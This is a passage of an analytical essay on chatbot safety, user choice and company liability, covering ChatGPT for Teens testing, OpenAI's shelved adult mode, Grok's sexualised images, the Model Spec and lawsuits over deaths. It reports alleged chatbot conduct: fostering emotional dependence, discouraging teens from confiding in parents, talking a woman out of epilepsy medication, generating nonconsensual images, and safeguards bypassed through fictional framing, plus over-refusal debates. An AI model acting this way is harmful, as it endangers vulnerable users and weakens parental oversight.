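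At any of these thresholds, millions of minors are still presumed to be adults. The provider can say that a user who passed the gate was probably an adult. But in a lawsuit over a 15-year-old, the user is known to have been a minor, and the question is whether the company should have noticed.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

In late 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s. A ban like this means the company doesn't have to decide which conversations suit a teenager, but it makes accurate age checks more important, because an error can give a 15-year-old the full adult product or deny an adult the main feature he came for.

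OpenAI still lets teenagers use the ordinary ChatGPT app but has changed what they get in it. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 and launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that switch on for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

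Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that, under OpenAI's rules for this mode, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Teenagers also get more frequent reminders to take a break. If it works, Altman's ban on discussing suicide with teenagers, even in fiction, will prevent them from getting past the safeguards the way Adam Raine allegedly did.

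### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. Its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it has full control over its findings. It tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. In October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

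Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and its answers to teenagers in crisis became shorter and better in substance, as the institute's director, Tom Siegel, said in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). But on matched prompts that called for crisis resources, hotline referrals fell from 33% to 23%, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

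To test age prediction, the researchers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts they had registered to adults. The prompts mentioned middle school, puberty and needing parents' permission, and sometimes included a statement that the user was 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode.

A week may be too short a test, because the system also relies on a user's habits over time, and a real teenager would leave more signs of their age. The result therefore gives no error rate for ordinary users. But a provider would have trouble claiming later that it took such a user for an adult, because if a boy writes that he is 13 and the chatbot acknowledges it, the company has his age in its own records.

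The institute also tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Its researchers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No alert arrived within an hour. The researchers received only four alerts across all their testing, all for accounts on which they had sent hundreds of sensitive prompts over several weeks.

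OpenAI objected that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the researchers "didn't wait long enough". Siegel replied that several of the accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts, which answers the objection at least for those accounts. Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children* reports that the institute also said OpenAI had confirmed beforehand that the features were fully launched. That confirmation doesn't rule out a delay, because a feature can be available everywhere and still take hours to start on a new account.

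Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, the delay matters to parents. A mother who finds a frightening message and links the accounts that evening may have no working alerts overnight, so OpenAI should tell her this during setup.

### What the controls ask of parents

Parental controls work only if the teenager and the parent both opt in, as ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) explains. A parent therefore has to know about the account, persuade the teenager to link it and choose the settings. She can then block ChatGPT during quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but she can't read the conversations. This protects the teenager's privacy, which matters especially if he has reason to fear a parent, though it means she must rely on OpenAI's software to detect danger. She also has to check that quiet hours are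 working, because the institute found that a teenager could get round them by changing the device's time zone.

No public figure appears to exist for how many families have linked their accounts. Those that have may well be families in which the teenager already talks to his parents. A boy who is hiding his despair has more reason to refuse, or to give an adult's birth date so that he is never asked to link accounts. Altman promised in September 2025 that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18, but it may have no parent to contact if the accounts aren't linked. He also promised that it would call the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

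OpenAI requires under-18s to have a parent's permission, but that rule does not show that a parent gave it. A father who did not know about his son's account did not agree to the risks by failing to object. OpenAI also cannot claim that Adam Raine's parents accepted the danger on his behalf, since it argues that he lacked their consent.

Parents who know about an account may have agreed to less than the provider assumes. Mathias Habib's family knew that he used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Permission for schoolwork does not cover months of confiding in a chatbot.

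Arizona alleges in its October 2026 lawsuit that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The Raines make a similar allegation. If these claims are true, the product undermined the supervision that OpenAI expects parents to provide.

Unreliable alerts could leave a family worse off than having no alerts at all, because parents who have set up alerts and receive none will naturally assume their child is safe and may watch the child less closely.

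OpenAI would have a much better argument against a parent who ignored a clear alert. That parent would share the blame and might recover less in a lawsuit. But the son did not decide to ignore the alert, and his parent's carelessness would not excuse a reply the chatbot should never have given him. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told the Associated Press that the company wanted the teen chatbot to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls".

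### Age as a stand-in for voluntariness

A perfect age gate would have admitted Zane Shamblin, who was 23, and Bowen Wan, who was 31. Their cases show why a provider can't infer that a user's decision was voluntary just because he was an adult. Lawsuits are not a random sample of harm, so these cases can't establish how the risk varies with age.

OpenAI justifies its age limit of 18 by pointing to differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotion. Mania or a week without sleep can impair some of the same abilities in a 40-year-old, and many 17-year-olds ordinarily reason well. The institute detected no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, although those two differ far more than a 17-year-old does from someone who has just turned 18.

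An age check also can't detect what a chatbot has done to a user's beliefs, so it could not have found the problem that Wan's parents allege. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who took no part in the institute's test, gave his opinion that chatbots' humanlike style is "not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well". An adult who understands that style may want it anyway, but a style that misleads a 17-year-old about what he is talking to could still mislead him at 18.

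Defenders of the line can reply that all legal ages are crude. The law lets a foolish 30-year-old sign a lease and stops a sensible 17-year-old from voting, because a birth date is easy to check and leaves officials little room for prejudice. Users and companies also know in advance which rules apply, which they wouldn't if providers had to judge whether each user was mature enough.

Screening adults for fitness would be worse. A provider would have to judge the state of mind of everyone who signed up, and people with a psychiatric diagnosis would probably be the first to lose access. Others would hide their symptoms to keep theirs. The screening would also make tens of millions of mistakes. Suppose that 0.15% of 900 million users are in danger, in line with OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning, and that a test is right 95% of the time, both for people in danger and for everyone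 else. It would correctly flag about 1.3 million people and wrongly flag about 45 million, or about 35 false alarms for each person correctly flagged.

This reply is convincing about who may have an account, but weaker about who should answer for what happens afterwards. A car-hire clerk checks a customer's age and licence without asking about his state of mind, but should still refuse him the keys if he is visibly unfit to drive. Similarly, a provider can admit adults without testing them and still respond to signs of danger in what one of them writes.

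OpenAI could also let adults opt in to some of the limits it now imposes on teenagers. A woman who knows she gets attached to chatbots when she is low could, while she is well, turn on a mode in which ChatGPT never calls itself her friend.

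## Where companies invoke user choice and where they do not

OpenAI wanted age checks partly so that it could give adults more freedom. When Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, he cited the principle of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI shelved the feature five months later. This bears on the company's appeals to user choice, because a principle that a company drops when it is inconvenient is poor support for a defence in court.

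### ChatGPT's adult mode

The idea predated the announcement. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) noted that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024. The company was exploring how to allow erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts" while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

Altman first aimed to release ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025. He said it would allow erotica without turning ChatGPT into a porn generator, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. An OpenAI executive later gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new target. In early March the company postponed the launch again, without setting a date. It wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making the model more intelligent and proactive, according to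 Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). A spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the objections that the newspaper's sources described:

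- Engineers struggled to get explicit material reliably out of models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.
- Members of OpenAI's advisory board warned that explicit chats could lead to unhealthy emotional attachments and serious harm to users' mental health. One spoke of a "sexy suicide coach".
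- Some employees could not see how the work served OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

In internal tests, the age-prediction system also misclassified about one user in ten. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against the mode, and the company later fired her. Thubron reports that OpenAI attributes the dismissal to a sex discrimination case against her and denies any link to her opposition. She denies the discrimination.

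OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In early September 2026 the adult content mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### What the principle was worth

OpenAI did not violate anyone's autonomy by shelving the mode. An adult who wants erotica can write it, buy it or use another company's chatbot. OpenAI is free to drop a product for any ordinary business reason, such as a shortage of engineers.

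The advisers feared that adults who had asked for the feature would become attached to the chatbot and be harmed as a result. If that is a good enough reason to withhold a product, then an adult's wish to use a product does not settle whether OpenAI should offer it. The company then can't consistently say that the same wish settles the matter when someone becomes attached to ordinary ChatGPT and is harmed.

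People became attached to GPT-4o even without an adult mode. According to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*, Bowen Wan's family points out that OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 handled emotional reliance and self-harm more safely. The company still kept GPT-4o available to ordinary users until 13 February 2026. It was therefore offering adults one product that carried a risk of attachment while preparing to withhold another, the adult mode. A possible justification is that taking away something people already rely on can hurt them in a way that never launching it does not.

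The investors' objection reflects less well on the principle, because complaining about "small upside" suggests that a larger profit might have changed their minds. But this shows only how those investors thought, and OpenAI may have had better reasons.

On a charitable reading, OpenAI listened to evidence. Altman was confident in October that the company could keep minors out, but tests then showed a high error rate, the models produced material nobody wanted, and advisers raised a danger he had not stressed. Going ahead anyway would have been worse. A doctor who believes in letting patients choose will still refuse to prescribe a drug if the manufacturer can't make it safely. Many critics would have said OpenAI was motivated by money if it had launched the mode, so they can't also treat the decision not to launch as proof of that motive.

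OpenAI's public statements make this reading hard to confirm. In early March, it cited higher priorities and mentioned none of the safety problems, and Android Authority concluded that the team did not seem to have run into obstacles. The objections also arrived close together, so outsiders can't tell which one decided the matter. If the advisers' warning did, OpenAI would probably act on it elsewhere, for instance by studying attachment in the chats it already allows.

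### Grok's images of people who chose nothing

Elon Musk's company xAI took the opposite approach with Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. According to Virginia's lawsuit, as described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), xAI promoted Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject. It also marketed a "spicy mode" for images. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

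In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users. Many uploaded photographs of real people, mostly women, and had Grok make sexualised versions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, of which around 23,000 appeared to depict children. The Tom's Guide article *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* notes that these figures are estimates, not a confirmed count of illegal images.

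Respect for users' choices might justify a sexual conversation between an adult and a chatbot, but not these images, because the people in the photographs didn't consent to them. Anyone who applies Mill's principle to Grok has to consider the woman in the photograph as well as the user, because she has a right to decide who sees her undressed.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. In January xAI limited the image tools to paying subscribers, which Virginia alleges "simply made that generation profitable". Requiring payment may have a more innocent purpose, because a card number makes an offender easier to trace, but that does little for the person in the picture. Later in January the company said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. According to Tom's Guide, Reuters found in February that Grok would still produce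 sexualised images of people even when the request said they had not consented.

Virginia and Oregon sued the Musk companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026, alleging that they misled the public about Grok's safeguards. According to Virginia's complaint, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Assuming good intent is reasonable when a request affects only the person making it, but when a user uploads a photograph of someone else, that person will suffer if the assumption is wrong and isn't in the conversation to object.

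The states also allege that the team testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*. The article also reports Oregon's claim that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI sent to the US centre for missing and exploited children initially contained enough information to act on. If these figures are right, respect for users' freedom does not easily explain them.

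SpaceX Super Intelligence does not defend the images as free choice. It calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", says it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and wants those people prosecuted. It is right that these users are guilty, since making such an image of a child is a serious crime. But the company has changed how it portrays users, much as the cigarette companies did in their statements. It marketed the tool to people who wanted fewer limits, and after the harm it described those who exploited the missing limits as outsiders who had abused its product.

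The company has made a different argument in a separate case, in which the British politician Jess Asato alleges that Grok users made sexualised images of her. It says it is not liable because a plainly made-up AI image does not invade anyone's privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

### Copyright and medical advice in the Wan complaint

The most precise charge of inconsistency is in the suit over the death of Bowen Wan, the engineer with epilepsy who stopped taking her medication. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. They allege negligence and defective design and accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

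Wan learned in November 2025 that Amazon would lay her off, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would spoil her job interviews. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT and found that she expressed concern about reducing the medication at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT reportedly told her "absolutely not to worry" and attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion". Her neurologist told the newspaper that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice, according to City News Service.

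A woman who raises the same worry 158 times is still making up her mind, and each answer she gets could sway her either way. That makes it harder to treat the outcome as a single free decision.

Her parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI's Model Spec makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but ranks its limits on medical advice lower. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they write in the complaint, as quoted by International Business Times UK. The Raines had made a simpler version of the argument in August 2025, when they contrasted OpenAI's technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material with its handling of self-harm.

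The Model Spec ranks its rules by who may change them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the scheme as a way to "maximize user freedom and developer control within safety constraints". A developer, in this scheme, is a company or person that builds an application on OpenAI's model. The October 2025 version contains these rules, among others:

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
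|---|---|---|
| Respect copyright, for example by refusing to give the full lyrics of a recent song | Root | Nobody |
| Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | Nobody |
| Avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it is wrong | Root | Nobody |
| No erotica or extreme gore, except in suitable contexts such as science or art | System | OpenAI |
| On medical, legal and financial matters, inform people without giving definitive advice | Developer | OpenAI and developers |
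| In mental health conversations, be supportive and do not recommend specific medication | User | OpenAI, developers and users |

The family is right that copyright ranks above medical advice. But its claim that OpenAI let users override its medical guidance, as summarised by International Business Times UK, goes too far. Under this version, developers could lift the general rule on medical advice, but users could not. Users could override the guidance on mental health conversations, but epilepsy is not a mental health condition. OpenAI issued another version dated 18 December 2025, shortly before Wan asked about reducing her medication, so the rankings may have changed by then.

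This correction helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave Wan definitive medical advice that its rulebook prohibited, and no instruction from her could have authorised it. That undermines any suggestion that she chose to switch off a protection. It also shifts the argument from the rule's rank to how well OpenAI trained the model to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

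One of the highest-ranking rules may also have covered the case. It required ChatGPT to avoid advice that could cause "immediate physical harm". Whether that includes a plan that grows more dangerous over several weeks is debatable, because a rule written about gas leaks and chainsaws could easily fail to cover slower dangers. OpenAI's rulebook did address safety, but it described the risk of quick injury more clearly than the risk of prolonged bad advice.

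OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It told reporters that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT, that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. In these statements, OpenAI did not blame Wan for her choice or explain why she was still using the older version, even though GPT-5 had been available since August 2025.

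### When respect for choice becomes an instruction

The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose, make a related complaint about the Model Spec. They allege that ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about recreational drugs in April 2024, but that OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions around the launch of GPT-4o the next month. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, they say the new instructions were to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to try to change people's minds.

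If that is accurate, OpenAI built an idea about autonomy into the model long before it needed a defence. But an adviser can respect autonomy without being neutral, and Mill readily allowed warnings and pleas. A friend who knows that a mixture of drugs could be fatal can try hard to talk someone out of taking it without being disrespectful. The reported instruction therefore goes further than Mill did, because it removes one of the protections he expected free adults to have.

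### Who gains from each choice

This table compares some choices that companies have given adult users with others they have denied or restricted. The gains are partly inferred, since companies seldom explain whose interests a rule serves.

| Choice | What an adult user gets | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with ChatGPT for hours | Allowed, with reminders to take breaks | Users who want company; OpenAI, if longer use brings in money |
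| Staying with GPT-4o after GPT-5 came out | Allowed until February 2026 | Users who preferred it; OpenAI, if they kept paying |
| Asking ChatGPT for insults about oneself | Allowed on request | Users |
| Erotica from ChatGPT | Promised, then withheld | OpenAI's reputation; adults at risk of attachment; minors who might pass as adults |
| Full lyrics of a recent song | Refused to everyone | Copyright owners; OpenAI, which avoids lawsuits |
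| Political persuasion tailored to oneself | Refused to everyone | People whom others might try to manipulate |
| Sexualised images of a real person from Grok | Allegedly available, from January to subscribers | xAI, through subscriptions; users who wanted the images |
| Taking OpenAI to court instead of arbitration | Available only to users who opt out within 30 days | Mainly OpenAI |

Many of these rules are equally consistent with Mill's principle and with corporate self-interest. Under Mill's principle, companies would leave people alone when the risk is their own and restrict them when it falls on others. A self-interested company would tend to do much the same, because copyright owners have lawyers to press their claims, while users who harm themselves may never complain. OpenAI's rules on song lyrics, for example, fit either explanation.

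The adult mode and Grok's images are more informative because Mill's principle and commercial interest predict different outcomes. Mill's principle favours giving erotica to willing adults, but OpenAI's investors saw little to gain from it, and OpenAI withheld it. The principle forbids sexualised images of people who have not consented, but xAI wanted new users, and Virginia alleges that the company allowed such images. Commercial interest predicts the outcome better in both cases. However, two cases are limited evidence, and both attracted attention because something had gone wrong. OpenAI also had a reason for withholding erotica that Mill would have accepted, since its age checks would have let some children through.

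The journalist Mike Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that launching a teenage version of ChatGPT amounts to an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. His argument is persuasive for limits that remove nothing valuable, such as stopping the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings for the user. It is less persuasive for the ban on explicit content, because novelists have a use for such content that a company should respect. Elgan also claims that OpenAI keeps the features because they are profitable, but the teenage version alone can't prove that motive.

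### Innocent reasons for inconsistent rules

Companies face different legal duties on different subjects. American copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, without proof of any financial loss. Nobody can put a comparable figure on the liability for a chatbot's bad medical advice, because courts have hardly begun to decide such cases. A cautious legal department would therefore ask for a strict rule about song lyrics first, even if nobody at the company thought copying them was worse than harming patients. OpenAI openly acknowledges this kind of motive in its Model Spec, which lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its three aims, next to empowering users and preventing serious harm.

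Legal exposure explains the difference without assuming that companies act in bad faith, but it doesn't show that they have any particular respect for users' choices either. On this account, companies give users freedom where the law has not yet made that expensive. Benjamin Schenck, a lawyer for Wan's parents, told a Seattle television station that the suit is meant to change this by creating "a cost" for companies whose designs do not put safety first.

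Harm to third parties is a stronger justification for restricting user choice. A user can't consent on a songwriter's behalf to giving her work away. The Model Spec's rule on political persuasion shows that this reasoning can also restrict harmless requests. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father asks ChatGPT to change his mind about a candidate. ChatGPT may offer him general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor them to him, even though he is an adult and asked for it. ChatGPT can't verify who he is, and according to the Model Spec, anyone could otherwise get round the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

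This justifies ranking copyright high but not ranking medical advice low. A patient who gets a confident wrong answer has not chosen to risk her own health in Mill's sense, and is closer to the man in his example who starts across a bridge without knowing it is unsafe.

Some rules are also much easier to follow than others. A program can compare an answer with the text of a known song, but telling medical information from medical advice takes judgment. In an example from the Model Spec, a user gets dizzy when he stands up. A good answer explains that a drop in blood pressure is a common cause and tells him when to see a doctor, while a bad one presents much the same fact as a diagnosis. The adult mode had a similar problem, because the engineers could not reliably get it to produce the permitted sexual content without the illegal kind.

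A ban on medical answers would also do a great deal of harm. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to International Business Times UK, and some of them have no doctor to ask. Letting developers change the medical rule has a sensible purpose too, because a hospital may want a tool that gives its doctors definite dose recommendations. But a licensed streaming service might want to display lyrics, and the copyright rule makes no exception for it. OpenAI was evidently willing to block some legitimate uses to protect copyright owners.

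The family's lawyers want to bar ChatGPT from giving any prescription guidance, which could stop it from explaining what a tablet is for. A narrower rule could let it explain the risks of stopping a drug but bar it from designing a plan to stop without the prescriber. Training a model to follow that rule would still take skill, and some adults would resent the rule. A rule against urging patients to hide a change in medication from their doctors would be easier to defend, because patients who want to keep the change secret can do so without a chatbot's encouragement.

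## What restrictions cost users

A rule that protects one user can take something valuable away from another. If these losses are large and common enough, a company that opposes the rule in the name of choice may be both sincere and right, even if opposing it also earns the company money.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had online workers spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Three of the four researchers later ran the experiments on how companion apps respond to farewells.

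| How they spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a stranger did, and the small fall for YouTube could be due to chance. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half the recruits for failing a check on what kinds of questions they had been asked. The results held when the researchers included them.

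In a second experiment, 314 people talked to Jessie every day for a week and were on average about six points less lonely after a session than before it. Another 362 people, who only reported how lonely they felt, also became less lonely over the week, so the gradual improvement in both groups can't be attributed to the chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that the daily sessions brought short-lived relief. A marketing professor whom Schoenberger interviewed similarly said the research showed "momentary relief from loneliness".

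A third experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal, unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that would only do sums, unit conversions and grammar made no difference to loneliness. People felt far more "heard" by the companion than by the other two.

A provider that made its chatbot cold to stop people getting attached would probably remove most of the benefit. But it could still remove the flattery. A chatbot can acknowledge that a woman feels hurt without agreeing that her friends are plotting against her. None of these experiments included a companion that was warm but willing to disagree, so they can't show how much of the comfort would remain.

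The participants were also only moderately lonely on average, and a test of loneliness can't show that a chatbot treats depression. Longer use may have different effects, since Fang and colleagues' trial linked heavy use to loneliness. *Can chatbots cure loneliness*, from the newsletter selfctrl, describes a two-week experiment in which students who chatted daily were in a better mood than students who kept a journal, but no less lonely. This second-hand account deserves less weight than the published experiments.

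For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is talking to nobody. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed six people who use chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user has a disability and saves her limited energy for the people she is able to see. She said that losing ChatGPT would not give her more of a social life: "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad." Another user thought that people would turn to humans if care were affordable. Six interviews can't show how many users are in this position, but those who are lose much more from a restriction than people who have a therapist and many friends.

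### Replika's change of February 2023

OpenAI shelved its adult mode before anyone had used it, but the companion app Replika removed a feature its users already had when it ended erotic role-play in early February 2023. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the app no longer allowed adult content. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes how a character called Lily Rose one day began to rebuff a user named Butterworth, who had spent three years with her and considered himself married to her.

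The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* reports on a study of 29 people who used Replika's romantic mode, some of whom described emotional breakdowns after an update abruptly changed their companions. The study shows that this grief can be severe, but the participants were more devoted than typical users, so it doesn't show that such grief is common. The youngest participant was 16, which is one reason a company might want limits on such a product.

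A good explanation may make a change less distressing. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of research at the MIT Media Lab, users' distress depends less on the technical change than on what they think happened. Many users distinguish the companion from the company that runs it. A man whose companion rejects him without explanation has good reason to take it personally.

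### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model again on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use.

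The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. In a base of 900 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 900,000 people, though the number is lower if OpenAI counted only those active on a given day. Most users also could not choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protests and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 of them (27%). Other people had practical complaints, including one who called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Some objected to the loss of choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed about 10% of roughly 57,000 posts as being about users' rights and the governance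 of AI.

The protests are hard to interpret, because users who grow attached to a model will defend it whether or not it is good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who treats the attachment itself as a safety concern for this reason. The loss is still painful, though, and the concern doesn't apply to a novelist who simply preferred GPT-4o's prose. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, but the concern is a better argument for withdrawing such a model gradually, with help for those who relied on the model, than for ignoring them.

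OpenAI did not mention safety among its reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although several families had already blamed the model for deaths. It also kept the model available to developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Bowen Wan, whose parents blame GPT-4o for her death and allege that it talked her out of taking her epilepsy medication, died the day before the withdrawal, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). Some users were pleading with OpenAI at the time to keep the model.

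### Refusals and hotline referrals

When someone mentions suicide, a chatbot can refuse to discuss it, give a crisis line number, keep talking, or combine these. Clinicians generally want it to do more than recite a number. Gatekeeper training, which prepares ordinary people to help someone in a suicidal crisis, teaches them to bring up suicide openly, encourage the person to get help, and connect the person with someone who can provide it.

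*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 chatbots with that standard, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, nearly always in its first reply, but their responses to refusals differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, although it kept asking whether the user was safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending help after the tenth refusal but rarely asked about safety.

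The chatbots rarely tried to find out why users were refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 asked what stood in the way. A text line might suit someone who is afraid his parents would overhear a call, but a chatbot that repeats the same number won't learn this. The simulated users gave no reasons and had no life stories, and the chatbots ran without the extra instructions that consumer apps may add. Nepal and colleagues also stress that nobody has tested which response gets more people to seek help.

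Tang and colleagues' interviews suggest how users experience these responses. One man felt he was "losing a friend" when ChatGPT stopped engaging, but later decided that it was right to send him for help. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The woman with a disability was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because she feared that calling could bring the police to her door. When another user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, his chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he said infantilised him.

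The professionals still generally supported referral, because they did not trust a chatbot to judge someone's state of mind. "I think the best thing is just to defer in that moment," one said. But another thought that giving only a phone number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them", and suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use. In the accompanying survey, 21 professionals and 32 users rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful. The average ratings were close to neutral, at 4.1 for professionals and 3.6 for users. Most of the examples came from online complaints, so refusals in general may be better received.

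A scripted referral does most damage when it ends a conversation that was keeping someone steady. A hopeless person may conclude, as one professional put it, that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Referral works better as an addition to the conversation, and there is some evidence that models can refer people and keep talking to them. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Telling a model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made it more willing to engage but did not reliably make its answers safer. Giving it a protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky answers. Under the protocol, the model was to acknowledge what the person had written, check for immediate danger, help them reach support, and use the crisis response only in a crisis. Providers may therefore not have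 to choose between a cold chatbot and a dangerous one, although another model graded the answers and each was a reply to a single post, so the protocol still needs testing in long conversations.

### "Safety" can be a rationalization too

A company can use safety as a dishonest excuse, just as it can use choice. For example, it may end a conversation to reduce its own legal risk but tell the user it did so to protect them.

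Hotline referrals are especially prone to this because they are useful to a company in court even if nobody acts on them. OpenAI answered the Raines partly by pointing out that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Tang and colleagues worry that regulation, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services, may push companies towards standard replies that favour "legal defensibility" over the person's situation. Counting how often a chatbot gives out a hotline number provides a company with evidence of its diligence, but very little evidence of users' safety unless it also studies whether they get help.

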